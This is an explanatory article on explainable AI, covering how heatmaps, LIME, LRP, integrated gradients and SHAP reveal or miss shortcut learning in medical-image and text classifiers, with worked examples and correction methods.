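Blake and colleagues used ReX, a relative of occlusion, on a network that detects tumours in brain scans and had classified about 91% of test images correctly. ReX hides parts of a scan and searches for a small region that is enough on its own for the network to give the same answer. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post from a British research hub on healthcare AI, shows two of the results. The network correctly detected a tumour in both scans, but the region ReX found lies on the tumour in one and on an eyeball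 in the other. Blake and colleagues suspect that eyeballs have sharp edges like those of tumours. For this reason, developers of brain-imaging models often remove eyes and skull from the scans before training.

ReX shows that the eyeball was sufficient for the network to report a tumour. This is slightly weaker than CHAI's conclusion that the network used the eyeball rather than the tumour, because the tumour might also have been sufficient and might have contributed to the output for the full scan. Even so, the network is unsound, because it reports a tumour when shown little more than an eyeball.

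RISE, another method in the same comparison, covers images with random masks. It often highlighted the front of the head, even in scans that contained no eyes. The masks had almost never covered that area, so it was visible in nearly all the masked images that the network still classed as tumours. Someone who saw only the RISE heatmap could easily have mistaken this effect of the masks for a fault in the network.

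### What heatmaps and generated images added to the COVID-19 case

The COVID-19 heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted places where radiologists do not routinely look for the disease: left–right markers, arrows drawn on published figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. In one positive case, the heatmap highlighted only the diaphragm.

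A heatmap shows only where a cue is, so the researchers also generated counterfactual images. They trained one network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and another to do the reverse. They trained two more to distinguish the generated images from real ones, to push the results towards realism. To discourage unnecessary changes, the training also required that an image converted and then converted back match the original.

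The generated images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also different markers and different brightness along the borders. The generators learned from the datasets, not from the COVID-19 classifier, so these changes show which differences a classifier could use. The classifier reliably assigned the altered images to their new class. But the generators had changed lungs, markers and borders together, so this result cannot show which of the changes mattered.

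Editing the images tests more directly what the classifier relied on. The researchers swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The classifier's output for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01 in log odds, or from a probability of about one in a million to about 50%. The output for the positive image fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of almost 99%, so the classifier relied on much more than the marker in that image. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and hardly any changed either output as much. In another negative image, they moved the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive images. The probability rose from about 1 in 76,000 to just under 1%, which is a large change in the odds but too small to change the diagnosis.

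These edits are also the best evidence that the heatmaps were faithful, at least for the markers. Without the heatmaps, the researchers might not have thought to move the shoulders. The outside test had shown that something was wrong and roughly how much performance depended on it, but it could not identify the cue. The researchers had suspected a shortcut before computing anything because they knew how other groups had assembled their data.

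Heatmaps contributed even less to the pneumonia study. Its evidence comes from the pneumonia rates, the outside tests and the five training sets, and its only heatmaps are for the network that identified the hospital. Zech and colleagues showed that tags help to identify the hospital and that pneumonia models exploit differences between hospitals, but they never tested whether the pneumonia models used the tags to do so. Later papers tend to merge the two findings. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025), for example, cites both X-ray studies as documenting that models exploited hospital tags when diagnosing pneumonia.

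Outside tests can miss shortcuts that also work at other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the chest from the front or the back, at hospitals they had not trained on. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the training and test hospitals, a classifier that relies on sex will keep part of its performance in the outside test. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from signs of disease. They showed that some shortcuts carry over between hospitals, but not how much of the remaining performance came from them.

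Zech and colleagues give a more troubling example. Many X-rays of a collapsed lung show the chest tube that doctors inserted to treat it. A network that relies on the tube could pass tests at many hospitals and then miss untreated patients who have just arrived in the emergency department. A heatmap might well expose this, since the tube appears in a specific part of the image.

### Why a heatmap over the lungs is weak evidence

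Suppose a hospital tests two COVID-19 classifiers and both produce heatmaps that highlight the lungs. One classifier responds to the hazy patches that the infection causes, while the other responds to contrast because the positive images in its training data came from printed figures with washed-out greys. The second heatmap can still highlight the lungs because they fill much of a chest X-ray and contrast is as visible there as anywhere else. As with the two hospitals' creatinine lists, both heatmaps may be faithful without showing which classifier to trust.

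*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a search for such cues in real data, using test networks that each target a particular cue. If a test network can separate the positive images in a dataset from the negative ones, a classifier could use that cue as a shortcut. The search found usable differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset made by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain other shortcuts.

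Information about the hospital is also spread across the image. When Zech and colleagues separately examined each cell in the 7 by 7 grid of the network that identified the hospital, an average of 36 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. Some of that information may have come from elsewhere in the image, because a cell in a late layer draws on pixels well beyond its own square. This also makes Grad-CAM harder to interpret, since a highlighted cell over the lung can partly reflect a marker outside the lung.

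In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux trained a network that isolated the lungs before classifying them. Its heatmaps matched the areas that radiologists had marked as potentially important, but further experiments pointed to bias in the data. Removing everything outside the lungs gets rid of markers and shoulders but doesn't change the image's sharpness or contrast.

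A heatmap is therefore more informative when it looks wrong than when it looks right. Heat on a marker or an eyeball raises a specific suspicion that one can test by editing the image, but many unsound classifiers produce heat on the lungs just as a sound one would. A single image is also not enough, whatever it shows. Janizek told the Allen School that a system can appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems become clear only over many.

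### Correcting a shortcut

DeGrave and colleagues recommend that hospitals collect and process the images of sick and healthy patients in the same way. They also suggest having the network predict something closer to what an X-ray can show, such as a score for how much of the lung is affected. When new data are not available, developers can try to correct the network itself, and several recent methods use attributions to do this.

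One approach, called right for the right reasons, changes the training. A person marks the irrelevant parts of each image, and training then minimises

prediction error + λ × (size of the gradient in the marked parts)²

with λ setting how heavily the second term counts. (The original version also penalises large weights.) The penalty teaches the network to ignore small changes to a marker. The weakness is that a gradient can be small at one image and large at another that looks almost identical, so a network can satisfy the penalty and still depend on the marker. Ghitu and colleagues instead penalise the largest gradient they can find when they vary the marked parts. They report 20% fewer errors on test data than the best earlier methods of this kind, and say that marking 20% of the training images can be enough. Their tests included a task derived from medical images. But a person can draw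 a mask around a token in the corner, and nobody can draw one around low contrast.

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which repairs a network after training. The method starts with a pair of images, one with the misleading cue and one with the cue removed. It uses the image with the cue as the reference for integrated gradients, so that the attributions divide up the change in output caused by removing the cue. It computes these attributions for each layer, uses them to estimate where an edit would help most, and slightly changes the weights there so that the network treats the image with the cue more like the cleaned one. The paper reports that a single cleaned image can be enough, and it also tests the method on photographs of skin lesions. To remove the cue from an image, someone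 must already know what it is.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five correction methods under conditions closer to those in a hospital, with little data and a cue that almost always matched the diagnosis. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation. It generates altered versions of the training images, similar to the generated X-rays above, and adds them to the training data to break the link between cue and diagnosis.

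The other four methods require labels showing which training images contain the cue. Adding these labels by hand is often impractical, so Delzer and Bender also tried a program that groups images by the similarity of their heatmaps. It performed poorly when the cue was complex or when very few images broke the pattern.

Having so few of these images also makes it hard for developers to choose between corrected networks. If a validation set of 500 X-rays includes only five COVID-19 patients with the "wrong" marker, misclassifying one of them lowers accuracy in that group by 20 percentage points, so the choice depends largely on luck. Delzer and Bender call this a significant obstacle to using such networks where safety matters. The shortage was worse in the COVID-19 data that DeGrave and colleagues reconstructed. Only 96 of the more than 112,000 negative images came from the same source as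 the positive ones, and none of the positive images came from the NIH. A correction method would have had no COVID-19 patients from the NIH to learn from or be tested on.

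## Experiments that test whether explanations reveal what a model learned

DeGrave and colleagues suspected a shortcut before they computed any heatmaps, because they knew where their X-rays came from. A hospital that buys a finished model rarely knows this much about the training data, so it would have to spot signs of a shortcut in the explanations. Two much-cited demonstrations, one with wolves and one with horses, suggest that this is possible. Later researchers also looked at explanations for models that had not learned the shortcut, a comparison the demonstrations mostly lacked.

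### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

In one experiment, 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled pictures as huskies or wolves. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten pictures with explanations and answered again.

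| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations came from LIME, which the same paper introduced. For a photograph, the software first divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out and runs the classifier on each copy. Finally, it fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are visible. The fit minimises

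Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,

where z is an altered copy, f(z) is the classifier's output for it and g(z) is the linear model's prediction. The weight π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how quickly. A cap on the number of patches keeps the explanation short.

Suppose a picture has only two patches, snow and animal. The probability of "wolf" is 0.9 with both visible, 0.8 with only the snow, 0.2 with only the animal and 0.1 with neither. The linear model 0.1 + 0.7 × snow + 0.1 × animal fits all four outputs exactly, so the snow gets an attribution of 0.7 and the animal 0.1.

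Real classifiers rarely fit this neatly. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the output is far from linear even close to the original input, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind. A list of patches also can't explain a cue that covers the whole image. Their example is a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", and washed-out contrast in an X-ray is the same sort of cue. Because the software greys out patches, LIME is also open to the missingness bias that Jain and colleagues described.

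The number of students who trusted the flawed classifier fell sharply, from 10 to 3, but nobody saw explanations for a sound wolf classifier, so we can't tell how many students would have come to distrust that one too. The students were also seeing the same pictures for the second time, and nearly half had thought of snow before they saw any explanations.

Another experiment in the paper compared two classifiers that sorted internet postings into Christianity and atheism. The first was 94.0% accurate on test data but relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training texts, nearly always in the atheism class. The second was 88.6% accurate, after the researchers removed many such words from its training data. On newly collected web pages, however, the first was only 57.3% accurate and the second 69.0%. People recruited online, who were not experts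 in machine learning, saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and were good at choosing the better one. A cruder explanation method also worked, but less well than LIME. This is evidence that explanations can help people choose between a sound and an unsound model. The case was favourable, though, because "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with religion and comparing two models is easier than judging one alone.

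### The photographer's tag

The horse classifier from the first section comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around him. The paper compares two classifiers trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises an image's local patterns as a long list of statistics. Both were accurate on horses. But for one horse photograph, the neural network's heatmap was hottest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was hottest in the lower left corner, where there was a photographer's source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which had gone unnoticed even though the dataset was widely used.

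The researchers made the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. LRP starts with the output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit's share, called its relevance, goes to the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, zᵢⱼ is unit i's contribution to unit j, and the sum over k is the total of all contributions to unit j. If a unit with a relevance of 8 received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, those two units get relevances of 6 and 2. The process ends at the pixels, whose scores add up to the output. Contributions can be negative. If a unit with a relevance of 1 received 5 and −4, the shares are +5 and −4, both much larger in magnitude than the relevance being divided. To deal with this, the LRP-ε variant of the rule adds a small number to the denominator,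 and the LRP-αβ variant treats positive and negative contributions separately.

The heatmap raised only a suspicion, which the researchers then tested by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's output for "horse" but hardly changed the neural network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". These results would be convincing even to someone who didn't trust LRP.

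*How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) draws the same conclusion from less evidence. It describes another neural network trained on the same photographs and presents a heatmap with high relevance on the watermark as confirmation that the network relied on it. The network may have done so, but Lapuschkin and colleagues' neural network virtually ignored the watermark, so the watermark's presence in the training data is not enough to show that a network uses it.

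### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

A heatmap is of little use as a check if it would look the same for a network that had learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, until nothing it had learned was left. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of the labels. That network did no better than guessing on new images. A heatmap that reflects what a network has learned should change considerably in both tests.

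Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the tests, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values at each step back through the network. In the first test, the heatmaps from the two failed methods barely changed, no matter how many layers the researchers randomised.

The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the scores. The outline of a bird was still visible after they randomised several blocks of the network. But the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. It stayed high only if they ignored whether scores were positive or negative.

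This happens because integrated gradients, with a black reference image, scores each pixel by multiplying its brightness by an average gradient. For example, four pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit might include two in the black background (0) and two in the white stroke (1).

| | Background | Background | Stroke | Stroke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average gradient, trained network | 3 | −2 | 0.5 | −1 |
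| Score | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Average gradient, random network | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | −2 | +1.5 |

Both heatmaps trace the stroke because the background scores zero for any network. The scores on the stroke differ between the two in sign and size, but a display that uses brightness for importance hides the signs.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output. A person who sees a bird's outline in a heatmap can easily take it as proof that the network recognised the bird.

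*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, reporting that the results of the randomisation test depend on the images. Its experiments used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to predict the digit and another to predict the shape. The heatmaps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on these tasks, so guided backpropagation's failure in the original test does not show that it will fail everywhere. The modified test is also closer to what a buyer needs, because it compares two trained networks that rely on different objects. But the objects were in separate parts of the picture, and the researchers knew which one to look for.

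### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

An engineer might receive a network that diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment built around this situation.

The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. To create a shortcut, they added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If this switched the prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, they counted the network as relying on the shortcut. For comparison, they used normal networks, defined as those that switched less than 10% of the time for all three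 cues and every class.

They tested four attribution methods and two other kinds of explanation. One of these, concept activation, measures how far an output depends on a concept that the user defines, such as stripes. The other ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. For each method, the researchers made three comparisons:

- whether an explanation from the unsound network highlights the cue when the cue is in the image
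- whether explanations from the sound and unsound networks look alike when the cue is absent
- whether a sound network's explanation also appears to implicate the cue when someone adds it to an image

The attribution methods could pick out a visible cue such as the tag when the researchers knew what to look for, but were less effective for the blurred background. None of the methods could conclusively reveal that a network was unsound when the images did not contain the cue. The attribution methods were also prone to highlighting cues that the network did not rely on.

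The second result occurs because a heatmap can't highlight the tag if none of the engineer's X-rays has it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise users to compute attributions for images that contain the suspected cue, and for the output class that the cue would favour. But this advice only helps someone who already suspects a particular cue.

They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts but not the other. In each condition, participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the predictions. None of the explanations helped people detect the shortcut without a warning. Among those who were warned, only concept activation helped, and only for visible cues. The heatmaps,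 which averaged gradients over noisy copies of the image, did not help either group.

Different conditions may explain why this result seems to contradict the husky experiment. Ribeiro and colleagues chose students who knew about misleading correlations, asked them directly how the classifier told the animals apart, and included two telling errors among only ten pictures. Participants in the later study had to think for themselves that the model might be relying on a misleading correlation.

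Heatmaps have sometimes revealed a shortcut that nobody suspected. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a program called SpRAy, which shrinks the heatmaps for a class of images to a common size and groups similar ones. For the horse pictures, it found four groups: horse and rider, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. For aeroplanes, it found a group of the neural network's heatmaps with heat along the borders. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the others, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. They had missed this pattern when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that the network used it as a cue. However, SpRAy performed poorly in Delzer and Bender's tests when few images broke the pattern, so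 it may miss the most firmly established shortcuts.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some kinds of explanation may be effective at revealing an unknown shortcut. It proposes a way to compare how well they do this. The aeroplane result supports that view. It also suggests that people may need software to find patterns across many heatmaps, because they can miss patterns that are there when they inspect the heatmaps one by one.

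### A watermark in three training sets

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, returned to the horse case, in which a heatmap had highlighted a tag that turned out to be a shortcut. Tags are also bright and have sharp edges, so the method might have highlighted this one even if it had not been a shortcut. To test this, they trained networks on 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs in three versions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half the images of each animal, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks.

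The table shows each group of networks' AUC on new images of all three kinds.

| Training images | Tested with watermark as shortcut | Tested with balanced watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark as shortcut | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced watermark | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks in the first row had learned the shortcut, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark no longer indicated the animal. The balanced networks performed about equally well in all three tests.

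The researchers then computed heatmaps for every test image, both with and without the watermark, using five methods: integrated gradients, LRP-ε, LRP-αβ, Gradient SHAP (which estimates Shapley values from gradients) and deconvolution (a forerunner of guided backpropagation). For each heatmap, they divided the average absolute pixel score in the watermark area by the average absolute pixel score in the whole image. A ratio of 2 means that the watermark area's average was twice the whole image's.

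The value was around 2 for all three groups of networks when the watermark was present, and around 1 when it was absent. If heatmaps mainly reflected shortcuts, it should have been high only for the first group. Across heatmaps, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation, depending on the method. Whether the network had learned the watermark as a shortcut or been trained with it equally on cats and dogs explained at most 3%. The difference between these two groups was in the expected direction for all five methods, but it was far too small to help someone looking at a single heatmap. The watermark's scores were highest for networks trained without any watermarks. An edge filter applied to the photographs, with no network involved, gave a similar pattern.

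Clark and colleagues also retrained the networks with inverted colour values, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The images contained the same information, and the networks performed about as well. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark area lower scores when the watermark was present. Integrated gradients did the same, except for networks trained without watermarks, which showed no clear shift. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark area higher scores.

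At least part of this reversal comes from the reference value. The researchers used zero as the reference for Gradient SHAP, and zero is a black image under the usual encoding but a white one under the inverted encoding. A light watermark differs greatly from black but little from white. A user who accepts the default may not realise that the software has chosen a reference.

A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. To create a shortcut, the researchers darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these had an AUC of 0.968, which fell to 0.643 when brightness no longer indicated the class. For four of the five methods, the score for lightness mainly followed the test image's brightness, regardless of what the network had learned. Deconvolution, the fifth method, gave extra weight to both dark and bright images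 only when brightness had been a shortcut in training.

### How far the watermark result goes

Clark and colleagues tested one standard type of network, with three convolutional layers, on two tasks, and left the attribution methods at their default settings. Other settings might do better, but the researchers point out that tuning usually requires knowing the right answer. They also did not measure whether the animals received as much attribution as the watermark.

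Ignoring the signs of the scores may matter more. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that randomizing a trained network's weights mainly changed the signs of its integrated gradients scores. A network that treats the watermark as evidence for "dog" should give it a positive total for that class, while a balanced network might give it positive and negative scores that roughly cancel. The 3% figure does not show whether signed totals would separate the two networks better.

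The horse case also doesn't fit an explanation based on brightness and edges alone. Lapuschkin and colleagues gave two classifiers the same photograph with the same tag, and only one heatmap highlighted the tag. However, the classifiers were different types of model, which require different versions of LRP.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps depend mostly on the test image and are largely independent of the model. Their data more firmly support the narrower claim that these heatmaps could not be used to tell a network with a shortcut from one without it. The heatmaps may still have been partly faithful. Networks trained without watermarks did worse on images that had them, with an AUC of 0.871 or 0.847 instead of 0.898, so the watermark was affecting their outputs and a faithful method should assign it some importance. The balanced networks coped with the watermark, but they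 may have needed to use its pixels to work out what was underneath.

### Features that help without being informative

A feature used in this way is called a suppressor. It has no statistical relationship with the target (the quantity that the model predicts), but it helps the model remove a disturbance from another feature. The simplest case has two features,

x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d,

where z is the target and d is a disturbance unrelated to it. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which gives exactly z.

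For example, z could be the weight of the fruit in a crate and d the weight of the empty crate. A scale gives x₁, the weight of the full crate, and x₂, the weight of the empty crate, is printed on its side. With 1 kg of fruit in a 4 kg crate, the features are 5 and 4. Measured against a reference of zero, their contributions are +5 and −4, which add up to the correct answer of 1. But knowing only that the empty crate weighs 4 kg doesn't help in guessing how much fruit is in it, provided that a crate's weight is unrelated to how much fruit it holds.

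A different reference doesn't remove the problem. If the average crate weighs 4 kg and holds 1 kg of fruit, a 6 kg crate with 1 kg of fruit gets contributions of +2 and −2. The crate's weight still has a large score, and a reader could easily mistake it for evidence that heavy crates contain less fruit.

This result passes the usual tests of faithfulness, because setting x₂ to zero changes the output from 1 to 5, so the model depends on x₂. Clark and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the tests, which reward methods for giving high scores to suppressors. They cite earlier work that proposes a stricter condition, under which a feature can count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. The −4 given to x₂ fails this condition because x₂ has no such association.

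But a method that receives only the model, one input and a reference value cannot check the condition, because whether x₂ is associated with the target is a fact about the data. The method would give the same +5 and −4 for the same model and input at a farm where heavy crates really do hold less fruit. The attribution correctly shows what the output depended on, but it is a mistake to read it as showing which features are related to the target. Clark and colleagues say that many developers of these methods also believe that high scores indicate informative features.

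If someone takes a high score for the crate's weight as evidence of a shortcut and retrains the model without it, the model will get worse. If crate weights have four times the variance of fruit weights, x₁ alone explains only 20% of the variation in the amount of fruit, while the two features together explain all of it. Clark and colleagues likewise argue that when a network uses the balanced watermark's pixels to remove the watermark, "correcting" the network would be unnecessary and might reduce accuracy.

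One remedy is to test separately whether each feature is associated with the target in the data. If the model uses a feature that has no such association, that feature is probably a suppressor. If the model uses a feature that does have one, it could be a shortcut or a real sign of disease. An expert has to decide which it is by judging whether the association will still hold where the hospital plans to use the model.

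### Known answers and edited cues

In some experiments, researchers already know which features the model uses, so they can check an explanation without interpreting a heatmap by eye. Ribeiro and colleagues trained small, readable models that used at most ten words for any text, and LIME found over 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to simple text models, but little evidence about whether it is faithful to a deep network that responds to patterns across thousands of pixels.

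They also trained pairs of classifiers that had about the same accuracy on validation data but differed by at least 5 percentage points on test data. The difference came from ten artificial features that were related to the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. A simulated user who rejected every artificial feature that appeared in the explanations could usually identify the better classifier. But the simulated user already knew which features were artificial, so this test also involved a known shortcut.

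When it isn't known what a real model learned, researchers can edit the suspected cue and see whether the output changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate this for text classifiers in *UNMASK*. One of their tasks is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In a standard training set for this task, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. They point out that this does not show that a classifier trained on the data relies on the word.

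The system first has a language model read training examples without their labels and propose surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. It keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. For each of these patterns, it then checks texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. If the classifier predicts the associated label more often for these texts than for texts without the pattern, the system then edits texts.

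A language model rewrites a text to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. The line of code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning is unchanged. The system then compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. If removing "never" lowers the probability of "contradiction" from 0.7 to 0.5, the change for that text is −0.2. For a pattern to count as a shortcut that the classifier uses, the average drop must be large enough and statistically significant.

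Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on the same sentence pairs. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa did not depend on patterns linked to contradiction that BERT used. The test thus distinguished cues available in the data from cues a model had learned to use, which the heatmaps in the watermark study failed to do. In a test on film reviews and similar texts, the system found patterns associated with the labels but none that the classifiers relied on, and retraining to correct for those patterns did not help. In the sentence-pair task, correcting for the confirmed patterns raised accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points on a test set designed to defeat such shortcuts.

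The system can only find cues that a language model proposes and that a line of code can detect. A rewritten sentence may also keep its meaning but differ from the original in more than the intended cue. When several suspected patterns occur in one text, the system by default removes them together, so part of a drop attributed to "never" may be due to another pattern. For a second task, detecting toxic comments, the researchers also used a stricter version that removes one pattern and keeps the others.

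## Using Shapley values to decide on a repair

When two patterns occur in the same text, it is hard to tell how much each one changes the output. The same problem occurs in models that predict machine failures, because one worn part can affect several sensors. Suppose a model uses a pump's vibration, its oil temperature and the hours since its last service to estimate the risk that it will fail within a month. For one pump, the estimate is 0.70, and the software displays an attribution for each feature. The technician can replace a bearing, replace the oil cooler, do both or leave the pump running.

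The reference values are the readings of a typical healthy pump. With all three features at reference, the model's output is 0.10. It is 0.40 with only vibration at its actual value, 0.20 with only oil temperature at its actual value, and 0.70 with both. Hours since service add nothing in any combination. Changing vibration to its actual value therefore adds 0.30 if oil temperature is still at reference, but 0.50 if oil temperature has already been changed. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all possible orders of changing the features.

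| Order | Vibration adds | Oil temperature adds |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration first | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Temperature first | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Vibration gets 0.40, temperature 0.20 and hours 0. The general formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the output when only those features have their actual values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For vibration it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for temperature alone, 1/6 for hours alone and 1/3 for both, so the sum is 0.10 + 0.083 + 0.05 + 0.167 = 0.40.

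The formula is the only one that satisfies four rules:

- The scores are complete, so here they add up to 0.60, the whole difference from the reference output.
- Two features that add the same amount to every combination get the same score.
- A feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- If a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods for applying Shapley values to models. Lundberg and Lee derive Shapley's formula from rules slightly different from his. Under one of their rules, consistency, a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination of features.

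### The score and the effect of a repair

If vibration returned to its reference value and the oil stayed hot, the predicted risk would fall from 0.70 to 0.20, a cut of 0.50, which is more than vibration's score of 0.40. Cooling the oil alone would cut the risk by 0.30, which is more than temperature's score of 0.20. The two cuts add up to 0.80, but making both repairs would cut the risk by only 0.60. The difference arises because 0.20 of the risk is present only when both readings are high, so either repair removes it and the sum counts it twice. The Shapley formula splits that 0.20 equally between the two features.

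The difference can change the decision. Suppose the company lets a pump run if its predicted risk is 0.25 or less. A technician who subtracts vibration's score from 0.70 would get 0.30 and conclude that fixing the vibration is not enough. But with the vibration fixed, the model's output would be 0.20, which is within the limit.

All of this concerns the model's output. The pump's actual risk falls only if the relation the model uses between vibration and failure is causal and the repair acts on the cause. If a loose bracket makes the vibration sensor rattle, tightening the bracket will lower the predicted risk to 0.20 but won't fix a worn bearing. A repair can also change more than one feature. A new bearing may also cool the oil by reducing friction, and the prediction would then fall to 0.10. A new oil cooler could lower the temperature, and with it the predicted risk, while the bearing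 keeps wearing out.

### How SHAP computes the scores

Most models cannot run with a sensor missing, so the software needs a substitute for v(S). Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. SHAP software often fills in the other features from recorded data as if they were independent of the known ones, which can combine readings that never occur together. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's Shapley value is its weight × (value − average value).

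The number of combinations doubles with every added feature. Three features have eight combinations, while 30 have more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee therefore also propose Kernel SHAP, which runs the model on a sample of combinations and fits a linear model to the outputs, much as LIME does. The difference lies in the weights. A combination with k of the n features present gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ],

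where C(n, k) is the number of combinations of that size. With 15 features, a combination containing one feature has a weight of 1/15 and one containing seven has a weight of 1/25,740. The weight is infinite when no features or all features are present, which forces the linear model to match those two outputs exactly.

The pump example shows why this gives Shapley values. If we leave out hours, the linear model is 0.10 + a × vibration + b × temperature, and a + b must equal 0.60 to match the full output. The two remaining combinations, vibration alone and temperature alone, count equally, so the fit minimises (0.30 − a)² + (0.10 − b)². The best fit is a = 0.40 and b = 0.20, which misses each of these two outputs by 0.10.

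Many maintenance models are ensembles of decision trees. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) showed how to compute exact Shapley values for trees without the running time growing exponentially. Sarpong and Commey give the running time of this algorithm, TreeSHAP, as proportional to T × L × D² for T trees with L leaves and a depth of D. For 1,000 trees with eight leaves and a depth of three, this product is 72,000, however many sensors the pump has. The algorithm is faster because only the features on the path to a leaf affect whether the model reaches it. *Explainable Adaptive Tree-based Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) notes that the rule about sums of models allows the software to explain each tree separately and add up the scores.

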